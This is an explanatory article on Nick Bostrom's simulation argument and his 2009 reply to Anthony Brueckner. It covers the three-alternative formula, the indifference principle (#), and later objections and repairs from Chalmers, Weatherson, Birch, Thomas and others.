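# Bostrom's 2009 reply to Brueckner on the simulation argument

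## The simulation argument as Bostrom published it in 2003

The philosopher Anthony Brueckner criticized Nick Bostrom's simulation argument in *The Simulation Argument again* (2008), published in the journal *Analysis* (volume 68, number 3, pages 224–226). Bostrom replied in the same journal a year later with *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations* (2009) (volume 69, number 3, pages 458–461). Bostrom worked at Oxford. Brueckner taught at the University of California, Santa Barbara, until his death in 2014, and wrote mostly on skepticism, the arguments that we cannot know the world is as it seems. In a campus notice, the university's chancellor, Yang (2014), described him as a leading figure in epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

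Bostrom (2003) first published the simulation argument in *Philosophical Quarterly*, in a paper titled *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* He argues that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilizations at our stage reach technological maturity, almost none of those that do run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, or almost all people with experiences like ours live in such simulations. The separate claim that we live in a computer simulation is called the simulation hypothesis.

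Bostrom starts with an assumption about minds and some estimates of computing power, and uses them in a short calculation. He applies a rule about rational belief only at the end.

### Minds on computers

The argument requires simulated people to be conscious, so Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the thesis that mental states can arise on many kinds of physical material. Silicon chips could then produce mental states, as nerve cells do, if they carried out the right computation. He grants that the thesis is "not entirely uncontroversial" and leaves its defence to other writers.

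Bostrom needs only a weak form of the substrate-independence thesis. He assumes that experience would arise if a computer replicated the structure of a human brain's computations in fine enough detail, for example down to the individual synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The thesis need not be a necessary truth, as long as a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious. He also does not assume that a program that behaves like a human must have experiences.

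Neurotransmitters and growth factors work on a smaller scale than that, and they matter to thought and learning. Bostrom assumes that they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computations. If, for example, two brains could not differ in experience without also differing in their synaptic discharges, then a simulation at the level of synapses would be detailed enough. In the later debate, a conscious person who exists only as part of a running simulation is called a Sim.

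### The cost of simulating everyone who has ever lived

Bostrom defines a posthuman civilization as one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and the available materials and energy allow, a stage he also calls technological maturity. He sets no date for it, and the argument works equally well if humanity needs hundreds of thousands of years to get there.

Bostrom estimates how much computation such a civilization would need, starting with a single human brain. One method scales up from the retinal tissue that enhances contrast, whose function engineers have already replicated, and gives about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain. Another uses the number of synapses and how often they fire, and gives 10^16 to 10^17. Simulating the senses adds almost nothing, since they deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second.

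He then multiplies by 100 billion people, 50 years per person and 30 million seconds per year to get roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the entire mental history of humankind. (The factors actually multiply to about 10^34 to 10^37, but the error doesn't affect anything that follows.) He uses the term "ancestor-simulation" for a simulation of that whole history that is detailed enough for its inhabitants to be conscious.

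The simulators also have to supply a world for these people, but Bostrom thinks most of the computing power would go to simulating brains, because the world needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything odd. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope only when somebody looked. They might have to simulate computers inside the simulation down to the individual logic element, because users can check the results. If an inhabitant did notice an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's brain state, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

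Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet, built on design principles already known, could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second. Such a machine could run a complete ancestor-simulation by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. By comparison, the fastest supercomputer on the June list from TOP500 (2026), the Chinese machine LineShine, reached about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 10^36 operations would take about 14 billion years.

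The brain figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That falls inside Bostrom's range, though matching what a brain can do is less demanding than replicating how it works. In 2008, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg gave much higher figures for full emulation, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists as 10^18 operations per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model that includes the neurons' electrophysiology, and 10^25 for one that also includes their metabolism. Even at 10^25, the planet-sized computer could simulate all of human history in about 25 minutes.

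So the estimates can be wrong by many orders of magnitude and still support the one claim they are needed for, that a posthuman civilization could run a huge number of ancestor-simulations on a tiny fraction of its resources. The formula has a separate term for whether any civilization would want to run them.

### The formula

Bostrom defines three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at a human level of technology that survive to the posthuman stage.
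- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations. A civilization counts as interested if it contains even a few individuals who want to run them and can afford a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that the interested civilizations run.

From these he calculates f_sim, the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who are Sims:

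f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / ((f_P × f_I × N_I) + 1)

He gives little explanation of where this comes from. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, reconstructs the reasoning as a head count. Imagine 1,000 civilizations at our level, in each of which H people live before the posthuman stage. That makes 1,000 × H people outside any simulation. Of the 1,000 civilizations, a fraction f_P become posthuman, a fraction f_I of those run simulations, and they run N_I each. Every ancestor-simulation repeats a history of H people, so the number of Sims is 1,000 × f_P × f_I × N_I × H. Divide the Sims by everybody, Sims and non-Sims together, and both the 1,000 and the H cancel out. What remains is the formula. (The count assumes that everybody with human-type experiences lives either in an ancestor-simulation or in the early, pre-posthuman history of a real civilization.)

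Read this way, the product f_P × f_I × N_I is simply the number of Sims for each person who is not one.

Suppose that one civilization in ten reaches the posthuman stage (f_P = 0.1), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations (f_I = 0.01), and that each interested civilization runs a million of them (N_I = 1,000,000). The product of these numbers is 1,000, so there are a thousand Sims for every other person, and f_sim is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Almost everyone is a Sim even though only one civilization in a thousand runs ancestor-simulations.

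If f_I is instead 0.00000001, so that one posthuman civilization in a hundred million is interested, the product falls to 0.001. There is then one Sim for every thousand other people, and f_sim is about 0.001.

### Why one of three things must be true

In the second case, f_sim can stay low when N_I is large only if at least one of the two fractions is minute, and the larger N_I is, the smaller that fraction must be. Suppose that f_sim is no higher than 0.99. Then there are at most 99 Sims for each non-Sim. If N_I is a million, f_P × f_I must be less than one in 10,000, so at least one of the two fractions must be below one in 100. If N_I is a trillion, at least one must be below one in 100,000.

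The computing estimates are Bostrom's reason for thinking that N_I is extremely large. When a complete ancestor-simulation costs a planet-sized computer a sliver of a second, a civilization that wants such simulations and has the means can run an enormous number. It follows that at least one of these holds:

1. f_P ≈ 0. Almost no civilizations at our level reach technological maturity.
2. f_I ≈ 0. Almost no technologically mature civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
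3. f_sim ≈ 1. Almost all people with experiences like ours are Sims.

More than one of the argument's three propositions could be true at once. For example, nearly all civilizations might die out, and the few that survive might not be interested in running simulations.

If the first alternative is true, humankind will almost certainly fail to become posthuman, since nothing suggests that our species is better protected than other species. Bostrom takes this failure to mean that humankind will go extinct.

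Because of how Bostrom defines f_I, the second alternative requires that virtually no mature civilization contain even a handful of rich individuals who would like to run ancestor-simulations and are free to do so. It could be false even if most posthumans found such simulations dull or cruel. Bostrom describes two ways it could be true. Nearly all advanced civilizations might come to regard the practice as immoral and also develop social structures that can enforce a ban on it. Or nearly all posthumans might lose the desire. They might be so far ahead of us intellectually that simulating their ancestors would teach them nothing, and they might consider recreation an inefficient way to get pleasure compared with stimulating the brain's reward centres.

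If the third alternative is true, the universe we observe is only a small part of what exists. The physics of the world that contains the computer running the simulation may or may not resemble ours.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) was the first publication to point out a gap in the formula as Bostrom printed it. H cancels only if the civilizations that run simulations have, on average, about as many people in their early history as those that do not. Suppose one civilization dies out after a trillion people have lived in it, while another becomes posthuman after only a billion and then simulates its own history 100 times. By the formula, 98 per cent of all these people are Sims, but the true figure is about 9 per cent, because the simulations repeat only the short history. Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs, either of which restores the three alternatives.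 The first assumes that the two kinds of civilization do not differ in early population by an astronomically large factor; in their worked example, the argument still holds with a factor of up to a million. The second counts only people at our own point in history, such as those born close to the arrival of the first fast computer processors, so that a long history contributes no more of them than a short one.

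### From a fraction to a belief

The fraction f_sim describes a population, so Bostrom adds a separate principle, labelled (#), to connect it to what people should believe about themselves. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences are Sims, and you have no information about which group you are in, then your credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that you are a Sim should be x, or Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x. He calls it a "bland indifference principle" and defends it partly by comparison with an undetectable stretch of DNA that a known share of the population carries.

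Given (#), anyone who accepts the third alternative should be nearly certain of being a Sim. The abstract of the 2003 paper combines these two steps by stating the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation". In the body of the paper, the third alternative is only the statement that f_sim is close to 1.

### Simulated civilizations with simulations of their own

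One of Brueckner's objections concerns a short passage on page 253 of the paper, where Bostrom writes that it "may be possible for simulated civilizations to become posthuman" and that they "may then run their own ancestor-simulations" on computers they build inside their simulated universe. The passage comes after the derivation, in a section on how to interpret the alternatives, and the formula does not depend on it.

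Such computers would be virtual machines, which are computers that exist as programs running on other computers. Bostrom's example is the small web program that runs on a simulated computer inside a desktop machine. Virtual machines can be stacked, with one simulating a second that simulates a third, and so on without limit. If we ever ran ancestor-simulations, he argues, that would be strong evidence against the first two alternatives, and we would have to conclude that we are Sims. We would also have to suspect that the people simulating us are Sims, and perhaps their makers too. Reality might have many levels, with hardware at the base level running all the others.

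Bostrom adds a reservation in the next paragraph. The base level has to supply the computing power for all of this, and simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much. In that case, he writes, we should expect our simulators to shut us down when we are about to become posthuman.

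## Three alternatives, not a claim that we are simulated

Brueckner writes that Bostrom has argued, from plausible assumptions, that we should believe ourselves to be "conscious computer simulations of humans". Bostrom rejects this in the opening paragraph of his reply. He says the simulation argument shows only that at least one of the three alternatives is true, and "it does not tell us which one". He also defends principle (#), which would make us nearly certain of being Sims if we knew that the third alternative held. But he does not claim that the third alternative holds, and he thinks we are probably not simulated. He rejects Brueckner's remark that Bostrom expects Sims to vastly outnumber humans for the same reason, since the remark restates the third alternative.

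Brueckner's sentence would be accurate if the plausible assumptions included that the first two alternatives are false. But Bostrom's assumptions are about minds and computing power, and they have no bearing on whether civilizations survive or what they want to do.

C follows from "A or B or C" only if there are further reasons to reject A and B. Similarly, a person who is certain that at least one of Bostrom's three alternatives is true must give the third at least the credence that remains after subtracting their credences in the first two from 100 per cent. Somebody who puts 50 per cent on almost no civilizations reaching maturity, and 30 per cent on almost no mature civilizations being interested in ancestor-simulations, must put at least 20 per cent on the third alternative. Somebody who puts 95 per cent on the first and 5 per cent on the second can put zero on the third. Only people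 who are confident that the first two are both false must give the third a high credence. For example, somebody who puts 1 per cent on each of the first two must put at least 98 per cent on the third.

As Birch states the conclusion in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, we should give significant credence to being simulated unless we are confident that posthuman civilizations are extremely rare, or that they are extremely rarely interested in simulating their ancestors.

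One can therefore accept the argument and still argue for one of the other alternatives, as Harris does for the second in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*. A civilization that cannot rule out being simulated has a selfish reason not to create conscious Sims. If it is simulated, its own simulation would draw on the computers that keep it in existence, and might overload them or lead whoever runs them to switch everything off. Harris expects civilizations that have survived long enough to build such simulations to take this risk seriously, so that almost none would go ahead. This is a strong claim, because the second alternative requires nearly every mature civilization to hold back, including any rich eccentrics in it. But if Harris is right, the simulation argument can be sound while the case for thinking that we are Sims is weak.

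### Why the misreading is easy

Bostrom's own wording is partly to blame, since the third alternative in the 2003 abstract is about us, and only the body of the paper states it as a fraction. The abstract's version comes from a draft that Bostrom put online in 2001, whose conclusion was also about the probability that we live in a simulation. For publication he changed the body but left that part of the abstract as it was. The 2009 reply is much clearer because it uses the fraction and lists (#) separately. But he returned to the abstract's wording in his 2011 paper with Kulczycki and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom 2025).

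Chalmers points out in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that the abstract's version does not strictly follow from Bostrom's premises. Suppose that the first two alternatives are false and almost everybody like us is a Sim, but that the available evidence leaves a careful person with a credence of only 30 per cent in being one. Then this person should not be almost certain of being a Sim, so all three items in the abstract are false. Chalmers says the premises do imply that we should have a high credence in the statement "one of the first two alternatives is true, or we are Sims", and a high credence in being Sims on the condition that the first two are false. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) rewords the conclusion to avoid the problem, but thinks it fairly clear that Bostrom meant the conditional claim.

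The popular versions invite the misreading more strongly. In May 2003, *Times Higher Education* published Bostrom's account for general readers, *Playthings of a higher mind* (Bostrom and Mourby, 2003). In the opening summary, he argues that "it is possible that we are just simulations", which describes the argument fairly. On his own website, however, the same essay has the subtitle "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High", although in the text he writes that the argument "does not purport to demonstrate that you are in a simulation". The entry *Simulation argument* on the discussion forum LessWrong begins by defining the simulation argument as an argument for the simulation hypothesis.

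Brueckner's slip was a common one. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, writes that most discussion has focused on what Thomas calls "the classic argument", which concludes that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. That argument needs a premise that Bostrom never asserted, that Sims greatly outnumber other people. Thomas says that Bostrom does not endorse the argument, yet the abstract of the same paper refers to "Bostrom's classic argument for the same conclusion".

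### What Bostrom himself believes

Bostrom has given rough figures for the simulation hypothesis several times. In the 2001 draft and the popular article of 2003, he suggested dividing credence roughly evenly between the three alternatives, about a third each. Carlsmith reports the same suggestion from the 2003 paper. In "Why Make a Matrix?", a 2005 chapter in a book on the *Matrix* films, Bostrom wrote that the probability might well be less than 50 per cent, and that "something like 20 percent would seem quite reasonable". PopMatters' *Lead Us Not Into Speculation, Nor Excessive Computation* reprints part of the chapter, and Harris cites the chapter for the 20 per cent figure. Carlsmith found the same figure in an FAQ from 2008, hedged with "perhaps" and "maybe".

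Bostrom then wrote in the 2009 reply that we are probably not simulated. In the 2025 FAQ, he assigns the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to give a number, partly because it could make his estimate seem more precise than it is.

These statements are consistent with one another. A third and a fifth are both below a half, so "probably not simulated" agrees with either, and either could count as substantial. Taken literally, the drop from a third to a fifth is a change of mind, but he offered both figures as rough. He also gives much the same reason from 2003 to 2025, that nobody has strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives. The 2025 wording is looser than the rest because a credence of 60 per cent would also be "substantial", so we cannot tell from the FAQ whether he still thinks that we are probably not Sims.

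If Bostrom gives the third alternative a credence of only 20 per cent, he must be at least 80 per cent confident that either almost no civilizations like ours reach maturity or almost none of the mature ones run ancestor-simulations. Both the even split and the 20 per cent figure appeared in print before Brueckner's article.

### Whether the three alternatives cover everything

Bostrom's correction leaves him defending the claim that at least one of the three alternatives is true, and later work found problems with that too. One is the gap in how the formula handles unequal early populations. Bostrom and Kulczycki construct a case in which this gap lets all three alternatives be false at once.

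A simpler case has ten civilizations. Nine of them mature after a billion people have lived in each, and each of the nine simulates its own history a thousand times. The tenth never matures, but a quadrillion people (10^15) live in it before it ends. Although most civilizations mature and all the mature ones run ancestor-simulations, Sims make up less than 1 per cent of the total, because there are 9 trillion of them and slightly more than a quadrillion other people. The original formula puts the Sims' share at 99.9 per cent.

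The first repair caps the factor by which early populations may differ. The reasoning, given in the appendix to the 2011 paper, is roughly as follows. Suppose the factor is at most a million and each simulating civilization runs at least a trillion ancestor-simulations. (On Bostrom's 2003 estimates, one planet-sized computer could do that in under two weeks.) If no more than 99 per cent of people are Sims, then for each civilization that runs simulations on this scale, more than 10,000 do not. If at least 99 of those matured, at most one mature civilization in a hundred runs such simulations, and the second alternative holds. If fewer than 99 matured, about 99 per cent or more of all civilizations never did, and the first alternative holds.

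If the simulating civilizations have about 100 billion people in their early histories, roughly the number born on Earth so far, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to exceed the assumed factor of a million. A steady population of 20 billion would take some 100 million years to reach that total, and Bostrom and Kulczycki think a species like ours would have matured or died out long before then. A population spread over many planets would reach it sooner, but a larger number of simulations would allow a larger factor.

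The second repair counts only people at our own point in history. Bostrom and Kulczycki give each person a "computer age birth rank" based on how close their birth was to the creation of the first processor running at one megahertz. The person born closest to that date has rank 1, the next closest rank 2, and so on. However long a history lasts, at most one person in it has rank one billion. So if simulated histories greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, nearly everybody with that rank is a Sim, even if the unsimulated histories contain far more people overall.

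This works only if we have no other evidence that we are non-Sims. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such evidence. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations which run ancestor-simulations always learn to do so within a year of building that first processor, and that they shut down any simulated civilization that takes more than a few years to learn. Our world has gone decades since the first such processor without learning how, which would then be evidence that we are not in a simulation.

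*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* criticizes both repairs. It reports mistakes found in an attempt to write the arguments out in formal logic, and it offers corrected versions that keep the three-way form. It also argues that vague words for quantity make the results sound more impressive than they are. The worked example above gives some idea of the problem, since "almost no mature civilizations" there covers anything up to one in a hundred, which could still be a great many simulators if mature civilizations were common.

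Chalmers objects that Bostrom's list is incomplete. He uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would keep Sims from becoming the majority of people like us, and Bostrom's first two alternatives are both sim blockers. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+* he adds several more. Intelligent Sims might be impossible, or conscious ones might be. Simulations might take too much computing power, or simulators might avoid making conscious Sims. Finally, mature civilizations might produce even larger numbers of unsimulated beings with experiences like ours, which Bostrom's formula leaves out, such as robots or biological humans on planets engineered to resemble the old Earth.

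Bostrom makes assumptions about consciousness and computing power, and doesn't list their being false among his alternatives. Chalmers calls this division between assumptions and alternatives "fairly arbitrary", since substrate-independence is hardly obvious. George Reisch, who edits the series in which "Why Make a Matrix?" appeared, made a similar complaint when he introduced the extract for PopMatters. He said Bostrom acknowledges that perhaps no amount of computation produces a conscious being, but leaves this possibility out of his list.

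Moving an assumption onto the list of alternatives makes no logical difference. "If programs can be conscious, then A or B or C" is equivalent to "programs cannot be conscious, or A or B or C". But the move matters to anyone who uses the list to decide what to believe. Someone might put 30 per cent on the first alternative, 20 per cent on the second and 30 per cent on programs being unable to have experiences. With the longer list, this person can give the third alternative as little as 20 per cent. If the list leaves out the assumption, the same person would seem to have to give the third alternative at least 50 per cent.

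Chalmers also considers the possibility that ours is the only unsimulated civilization of its kind in the galaxy. In that case, the absence of Sims would only require one civilization to die out or lose interest, which seems much easier to believe than a pattern that holds across nearly all civilizations. In his own version of the conclusion, we should be highly confident that one of three things is true: we are Sims, humanlike Sims are impossible, or they are possible but few humanlike non-Sims will create them.

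Carlsmith reduces the three alternatives to two. Either Sims do not make up most of the people who seem to live early in their civilization's history, or we are Sims. Every sim blocker, known or unknown, falls under the first alternative, and the argument no longer needs estimates of computing power. It limits which beliefs a person can combine. For example, if someone has a credence of 20 per cent that there are 999,999 Sims for every non-Sim among such people, their credence that they live in such a world and are one of its rare non-Sims can be at most one in five million.

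Carlsmith prefers this version because it does not depend on what we have learned about computers from a world that might itself be simulated. It also tells us less. Bostrom wanted a result about the future of civilizations like ours, and he insists in the 2025 FAQ that the argument depends on empirical premises about future technology. Without those premises, someone who thinks that most people like us are not Sims need not conclude that civilizations die out or lose interest.

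None of this makes Brueckner's reading correct. The error of 2011 and the extra sim blockers are further ways in which we might not be Sims, so they would weaken an argument that we are simulated, but Bostrom was not making that argument. Thomas attributes another objection to Brueckner, that the probability of Sims greatly outnumbering other people is inscrutable, meaning that nobody can say what it is. This is a problem for the classic argument, which requires that probability to be high. The three-way conclusion does not depend on a value for the probability, but Bostrom's even split and his 20 per cent do.

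## From the share of simulated people to one's own credence

According to principle (#), Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x, so someone who knows only that 70 per cent of people are Sims should have a credence of 0.7 in being one. In his 2009 reply, Bostrom covers the principle in one sentence without arguing for it. His arguments for it are in the 2003 paper.

### What the principle covers

Bostrom asks us to suppose that x per cent of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk DNA", and that only a laboratory test can reveal who they are. Unless you have had the test, your credence that you carry the sequence should be x per cent. The differences between carriers' and non-carriers' lives and thoughts don't matter, because none of them has any known link to the sequence. Bostrom uses the example to extend (#) beyond the easy case, where everybody in question has exactly your experiences, to cases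 where their experiences are only of the same general kind as yours.

The principle (#) covers only which observer you are, not how to divide your credence between theories about the world, so it does not support Bostrom's suggestion of an even split between the three alternatives. Rules of indifference that do cover theories run into Bertrand's paradox, in which the answer depends on how you describe what you don't know. Suppose you know only that a square has sides of at most 2 metres. If you treat all lengths as equally likely, the chance that the sides are under 1 metre is a half, but if you treat all areas as equally likely, it is a quarter. Bostrom thinks (#) avoids this problem because it applies only to which of the existing people you are.

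Bostrom also distinguishes (#) from the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the order of births to estimate how soon humanity will end. That argument requires you to reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who will ever live, even though you know you live in the early twenty-first century. Principle (#) applies only when you have no information about which group you belong to.

Bostrom's betting argument imagines that everybody bets on whether they are a Sim. If 99.9 per cent of people are Sims and everybody follows (#), 999 out of every 1,000 people win, whereas the same number would lose if everybody bet the other way. In 2019, the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed Bostrom with the suggestion that we simply live in an early generation, before anybody has created Sims. Bostrom gives the same answer to this suggestion in his 2025 FAQ. If everyone, simulated or not, guessed that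 they were in an early generation, almost everyone would be wrong.

Bostrom also argues from the limiting case: if everybody is a Sim, you can deduce that you are one. As the share of Sims rises from 98 per cent to 99.9999 per cent and beyond, your credence that you are one should therefore gradually approach certainty.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) disputed this in an email exchange with Bostrom. The real Napoleon has grounds for believing he is Napoleon that deluded people lack, so arguably his confidence should not fall however many of them there are. Similarly, a single remaining non-Sim might have grounds that no Sim has. Schwitzgebel was drawing on externalism, the view that a person's evidence or justification can depend on facts outside the mind. Bostrom replied that credence should change continuously as the situation does, and that people who bet on Schwitzgebel's odds would soon go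 broke. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog pointed out that an externalist can advise the real Napoleon to bet on being Napoleon and everyone else not to, and that few people would go broke if they all followed this advice. But the deluded cannot follow it, because each of them thinks he is the real Napoleon. Bostrom's betting argument is strongest if rational advice must be something people can apply from their own point of view.

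### From a condition to a number

Since (#) is conditional, it gives you a credence in being a Sim only once you have credences about f_sim. Suppose you give a credence of 1/3 to f_sim being 0.999 and 2/3 to its being 0.001. Then:

Cr(SIM) = (1/3 × 0.999) + (2/3 × 0.001) ≈ 0.334

Almost all of this comes from the first term. Chalmers notes in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that, in general, your credence in being a Sim should equal the fraction of Sims you expect.

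The inscrutability objection, which Thomas attributes to Brueckner, applies to the 1/3. If nobody can say whether that number should be 1/3 or 1/300, nobody can say whether the result should be 0.334 or about 0.004, and the simulation hypothesis has no definite probability.

The objection also can't consistently be applied to the third alternative alone. If you are confident that many civilizations mature and that many mature ones run ancestor-simulations, you are committed to a high credence in the third alternative, so you can't call its probability inscrutable. To be consistent, you would have to be just as agnostic about whether civilizations survive and what they want. The objection would threaten the three-way conclusion only if it extended to N_I, and so to what we know about the computing power of mature civilizations.

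### Weatherson's four readings

Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, accepts that Sims will vastly outnumber humans but denies that we should think we are probably Sims. He argues that (#) is plausible only as an instance of a general rule that, for any property, if you know that a fraction x of people have it, your credence that you have it should be x. He tests four readings of the rule on an imaginary, perfectly rational person called Rat.

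The principle is false if it is read as a rule about Rat's present credences in every property, because she may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and also know that she likes them.

The next reading covers only properties that Rat does not know whether she has. In Weatherson's counterexample, Rat stubbed her toe one evening while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument. She is confident that nobody else has had quite that experience. He defines a "suman" as a human who has had it or a Sim who has not. Since almost nobody has had it, the share of sumans is almost the same as the share of Sims. If more than 90 per cent of people are Sims, then under the rule Rat's credence is above 0.9 that she is a Sim and above 0.85 that she is a suman. But a Sim who is a suman has not had the experience, so her credence that she had it must be below 0.25, even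 though she knows that she did.

Weatherson then excludes any property about which Rat knows something more specific. She knows that if she is a suman, she is a human one, so the rule no longer applies to being a suman. But she also knows that if she is a Sim, she is a Sim who stubbed her toe that evening, so the rule no longer applies to being a Sim either and no longer supports (#).

On the last reading, the rule governs the credences Rat should have before she considers any of her evidence. Weatherson finds this reasonable, but to derive (#) from it, Bostrom must also assume that all of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is a Sim. Weatherson says that we may have no reason to think the evidence favours either side, but that this is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. Inferring independence from that lack of a reason would also imply that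 Rat's evening has no bearing on whether she is a suman, but it obviously does.

Bostrom answered in 2005 with *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson*. In his annotated list of the debate, he says the reply shows that Weatherson misinterprets the principle and does not address the original arguments for it. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, reports one point of agreement, that (#) is reasonable only as a constraint on credences before the evidence comes in. That leaves the independence premise as the main dispute.

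Suppose that 90 per cent of people are Sims, and that one person in a million, in either group, has had an evening like Rat's. Then 90 per cent of the people with such an evening are Sims, and 10 per cent are sumans. Given this evidence, Rat's credence in being a Sim stays at 0.9, while her credence in being a suman falls from about 0.9 to 0.1. If we assumed instead that such evenings are equally common among sumans and non-sumans, her credence in being a Sim would fall to 0.1. We have reason to prefer the first assumption, because an ancestor-simulation repeats a human history, so evenings like Rat's should be about as common inside it as outside. This is a good answer to the suman example, as long as most simulations copy human life fairly faithfully.

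Weatherson's other objection to the independence premise is externalist. A human who sees a dagger may have evidence that a Sim lacks, even if their experiences are identical. In the blog post *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, Weatherson (2004) writes that he can simply see that he is material. A Sim could not tell that she was a Sim, but it doesn't follow that a human cannot tell that he is human. Similarly, Weatherson can tell after two martinis that he can still walk down steep steps safely, even though after four he may be unable to tell that he no longer can.

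According to Thomas, Bostrom's 2005 answer was that in a world full of Sims "illusions are ubiquitous", and people who know this cannot take their perceptions at face value. Chalmers supports the same view with an example. If you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, you should be only 10 per cent confident that the one you are looking at is real, even if it is. Chalmers says most externalists allow other knowledge to defeat the evidence of the senses in this way. He mentions one exception, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, on whose view you might still know that you are seeing a zebra, although it would be unreasonable to believe it.

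In the zebra example, you already know how common the holograms are. Bostrom denies that we know most people are Sims, but (#) only concerns what we should believe if we did know this, so the example gives him the support he needs.

### Trusting physics and doubting one's hands

Birch thinks the simulation argument depends on selective skepticism. To show that N_I is large, Bostrom needs good scientific evidence about the physical limits of computation. To use (#), he needs our evidence not to show whether we have any feature that would distinguish humans from Sims, such as real human hands. Yet we seem to know at least as much about our own hands as about the limits of computation, and Bostrom can hold both assumptions only by denying this.

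Birch finds no good reason to think that, if we are Sims, the physics we observe resembles the physics of the computer that runs us. The simulators could convince us that powerful machines are possible without building virtual ones, by producing the appearance of them for a single observer. The apparent power of machines inside the simulation therefore does not show that the real computer is at least as powerful.

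In the 2025 FAQ, Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original reasoning is valid. In either case, at least one of the three alternatives is true.

The first case works easily with the abstract's version of the third alternative, which is about us, but not with the version about f_sim, since we might live in one of a handful of simulations in a world where computing power is scarce. The two cases then lead to four alternatives: we are Sims, f_P is close to 0, f_I is close to 0, or f_sim is close to 1.

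Birch had already considered this longer list, citing a 2008 version of the FAQ, and he argues that it does not constrain our credence in being Sims. He shows why by changing the DNA example. You hear that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. So you know that if you are not a carrier, the share is 60 per cent. Birch sees no reason why your credence in being a carrier should then be at least 0.6.

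Given what Birch says you know, however, your credence that you are a carrier should be at least 0.6. Either the share is 60 per cent and your credence should be 0.6, or the share is different and you are certainly a carrier. Your overall credence should therefore be a weighted average of 0.6 and 1.

His doubt has more force if hearing the figure is a clue to whether one is a carrier. Suppose all shares are initially equally likely and carriers hear a random figure. Then somebody who hears "60 per cent" should have a credence of only about 0.56 in being a carrier, but somebody who hears "99.9 per cent" should still have a credence of about 0.998, and Bostrom's argument concerns shares of that size. Birch could avoid the constraint only if Sims see a world with computing prospects like ours far less often than non-Sims do, or if he has evidence that we are human, of the kind Weatherson claims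 to have.

### Replacing the actual ratio with an expected one

Thomas shares the worry that Sims would know little about the base level, so he asks what we should expect if we are not Sims, because then our ordinary evidence does describe the base level. He needs only a high expected ratio of Sims to non-Sims, which is the average of the possible ratios weighted by their probabilities. Sims don't have to be in the majority, or even likely to exist.

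In Bostrom's example, if we are not Sims, there is a 90 per cent chance that there are no Sims like us and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 for every non-Sim. The expected ratio of Sims to non-Sims is therefore 10. If the possibility that you are a non-Sim in a world with Sims gets a weight of 1, the possibility that you are a non-Sim in a world without them gets 9, because it is nine times as likely. By the reasoning in (#), you are 100 times as likely to be a Sim as a non-Sim in the world with Sims, so that possibility gets 100. The odds that you are a Sim are then 100 to 10, or 10 to 1. They could be higher, since you might also be a Sim in a world whose base level is nothing like ours.

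This changes the earlier calculation. If 1/3 and 2/3 are estimates made on the condition that we are not Sims, the expected ratio is about 333 and, by the same indifference reasoning, the credence in being a Sim rises from 0.334 to at least 0.997. To get 0.334, you have to treat 1/3 as your overall credence that nearly everybody is a Sim, having already allowed for the possibility that you are one. Thomas doubts that evidence about computers and civilizations can support such an estimate, because it is evidence about the base level only if we live there. If he is right, we cannot conclude that we are "probably not simulated", as Bostrom does, just because we think our own descendants will probably not run simulations.

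Thomas says the inscrutability objection does not affect his argument. He does need some probability that our descendants would run simulations, but it can be very low. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a trillion Sims for every non-Sim still gives an expected ratio of a million to one.

The difficulty Thomas takes most seriously is deciding whom to count. He counts people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth and assumes that the rest of our evidence has little bearing on whether we are Sims. But we seem to know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while most simulated worlds might only look that way, because that would take less computation. If he counts only people in worlds that really are vast, few of them are Sims, but if he counts everybody, non-Sims have extra evidence that they are not Sims. Thomas tentatively suggests that we may know only how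 the universe looks. This is again the dispute over external evidence, which he does not claim to have settled.

### What running our own simulations would show

Thomas also rejects Bostrom's remark that if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have to conclude that we are Sims. He argues that finding such simulations in our world would raise the probability that we are Sims only if Sims are more likely than non-Sims to find them in theirs, and the opposite may be true.

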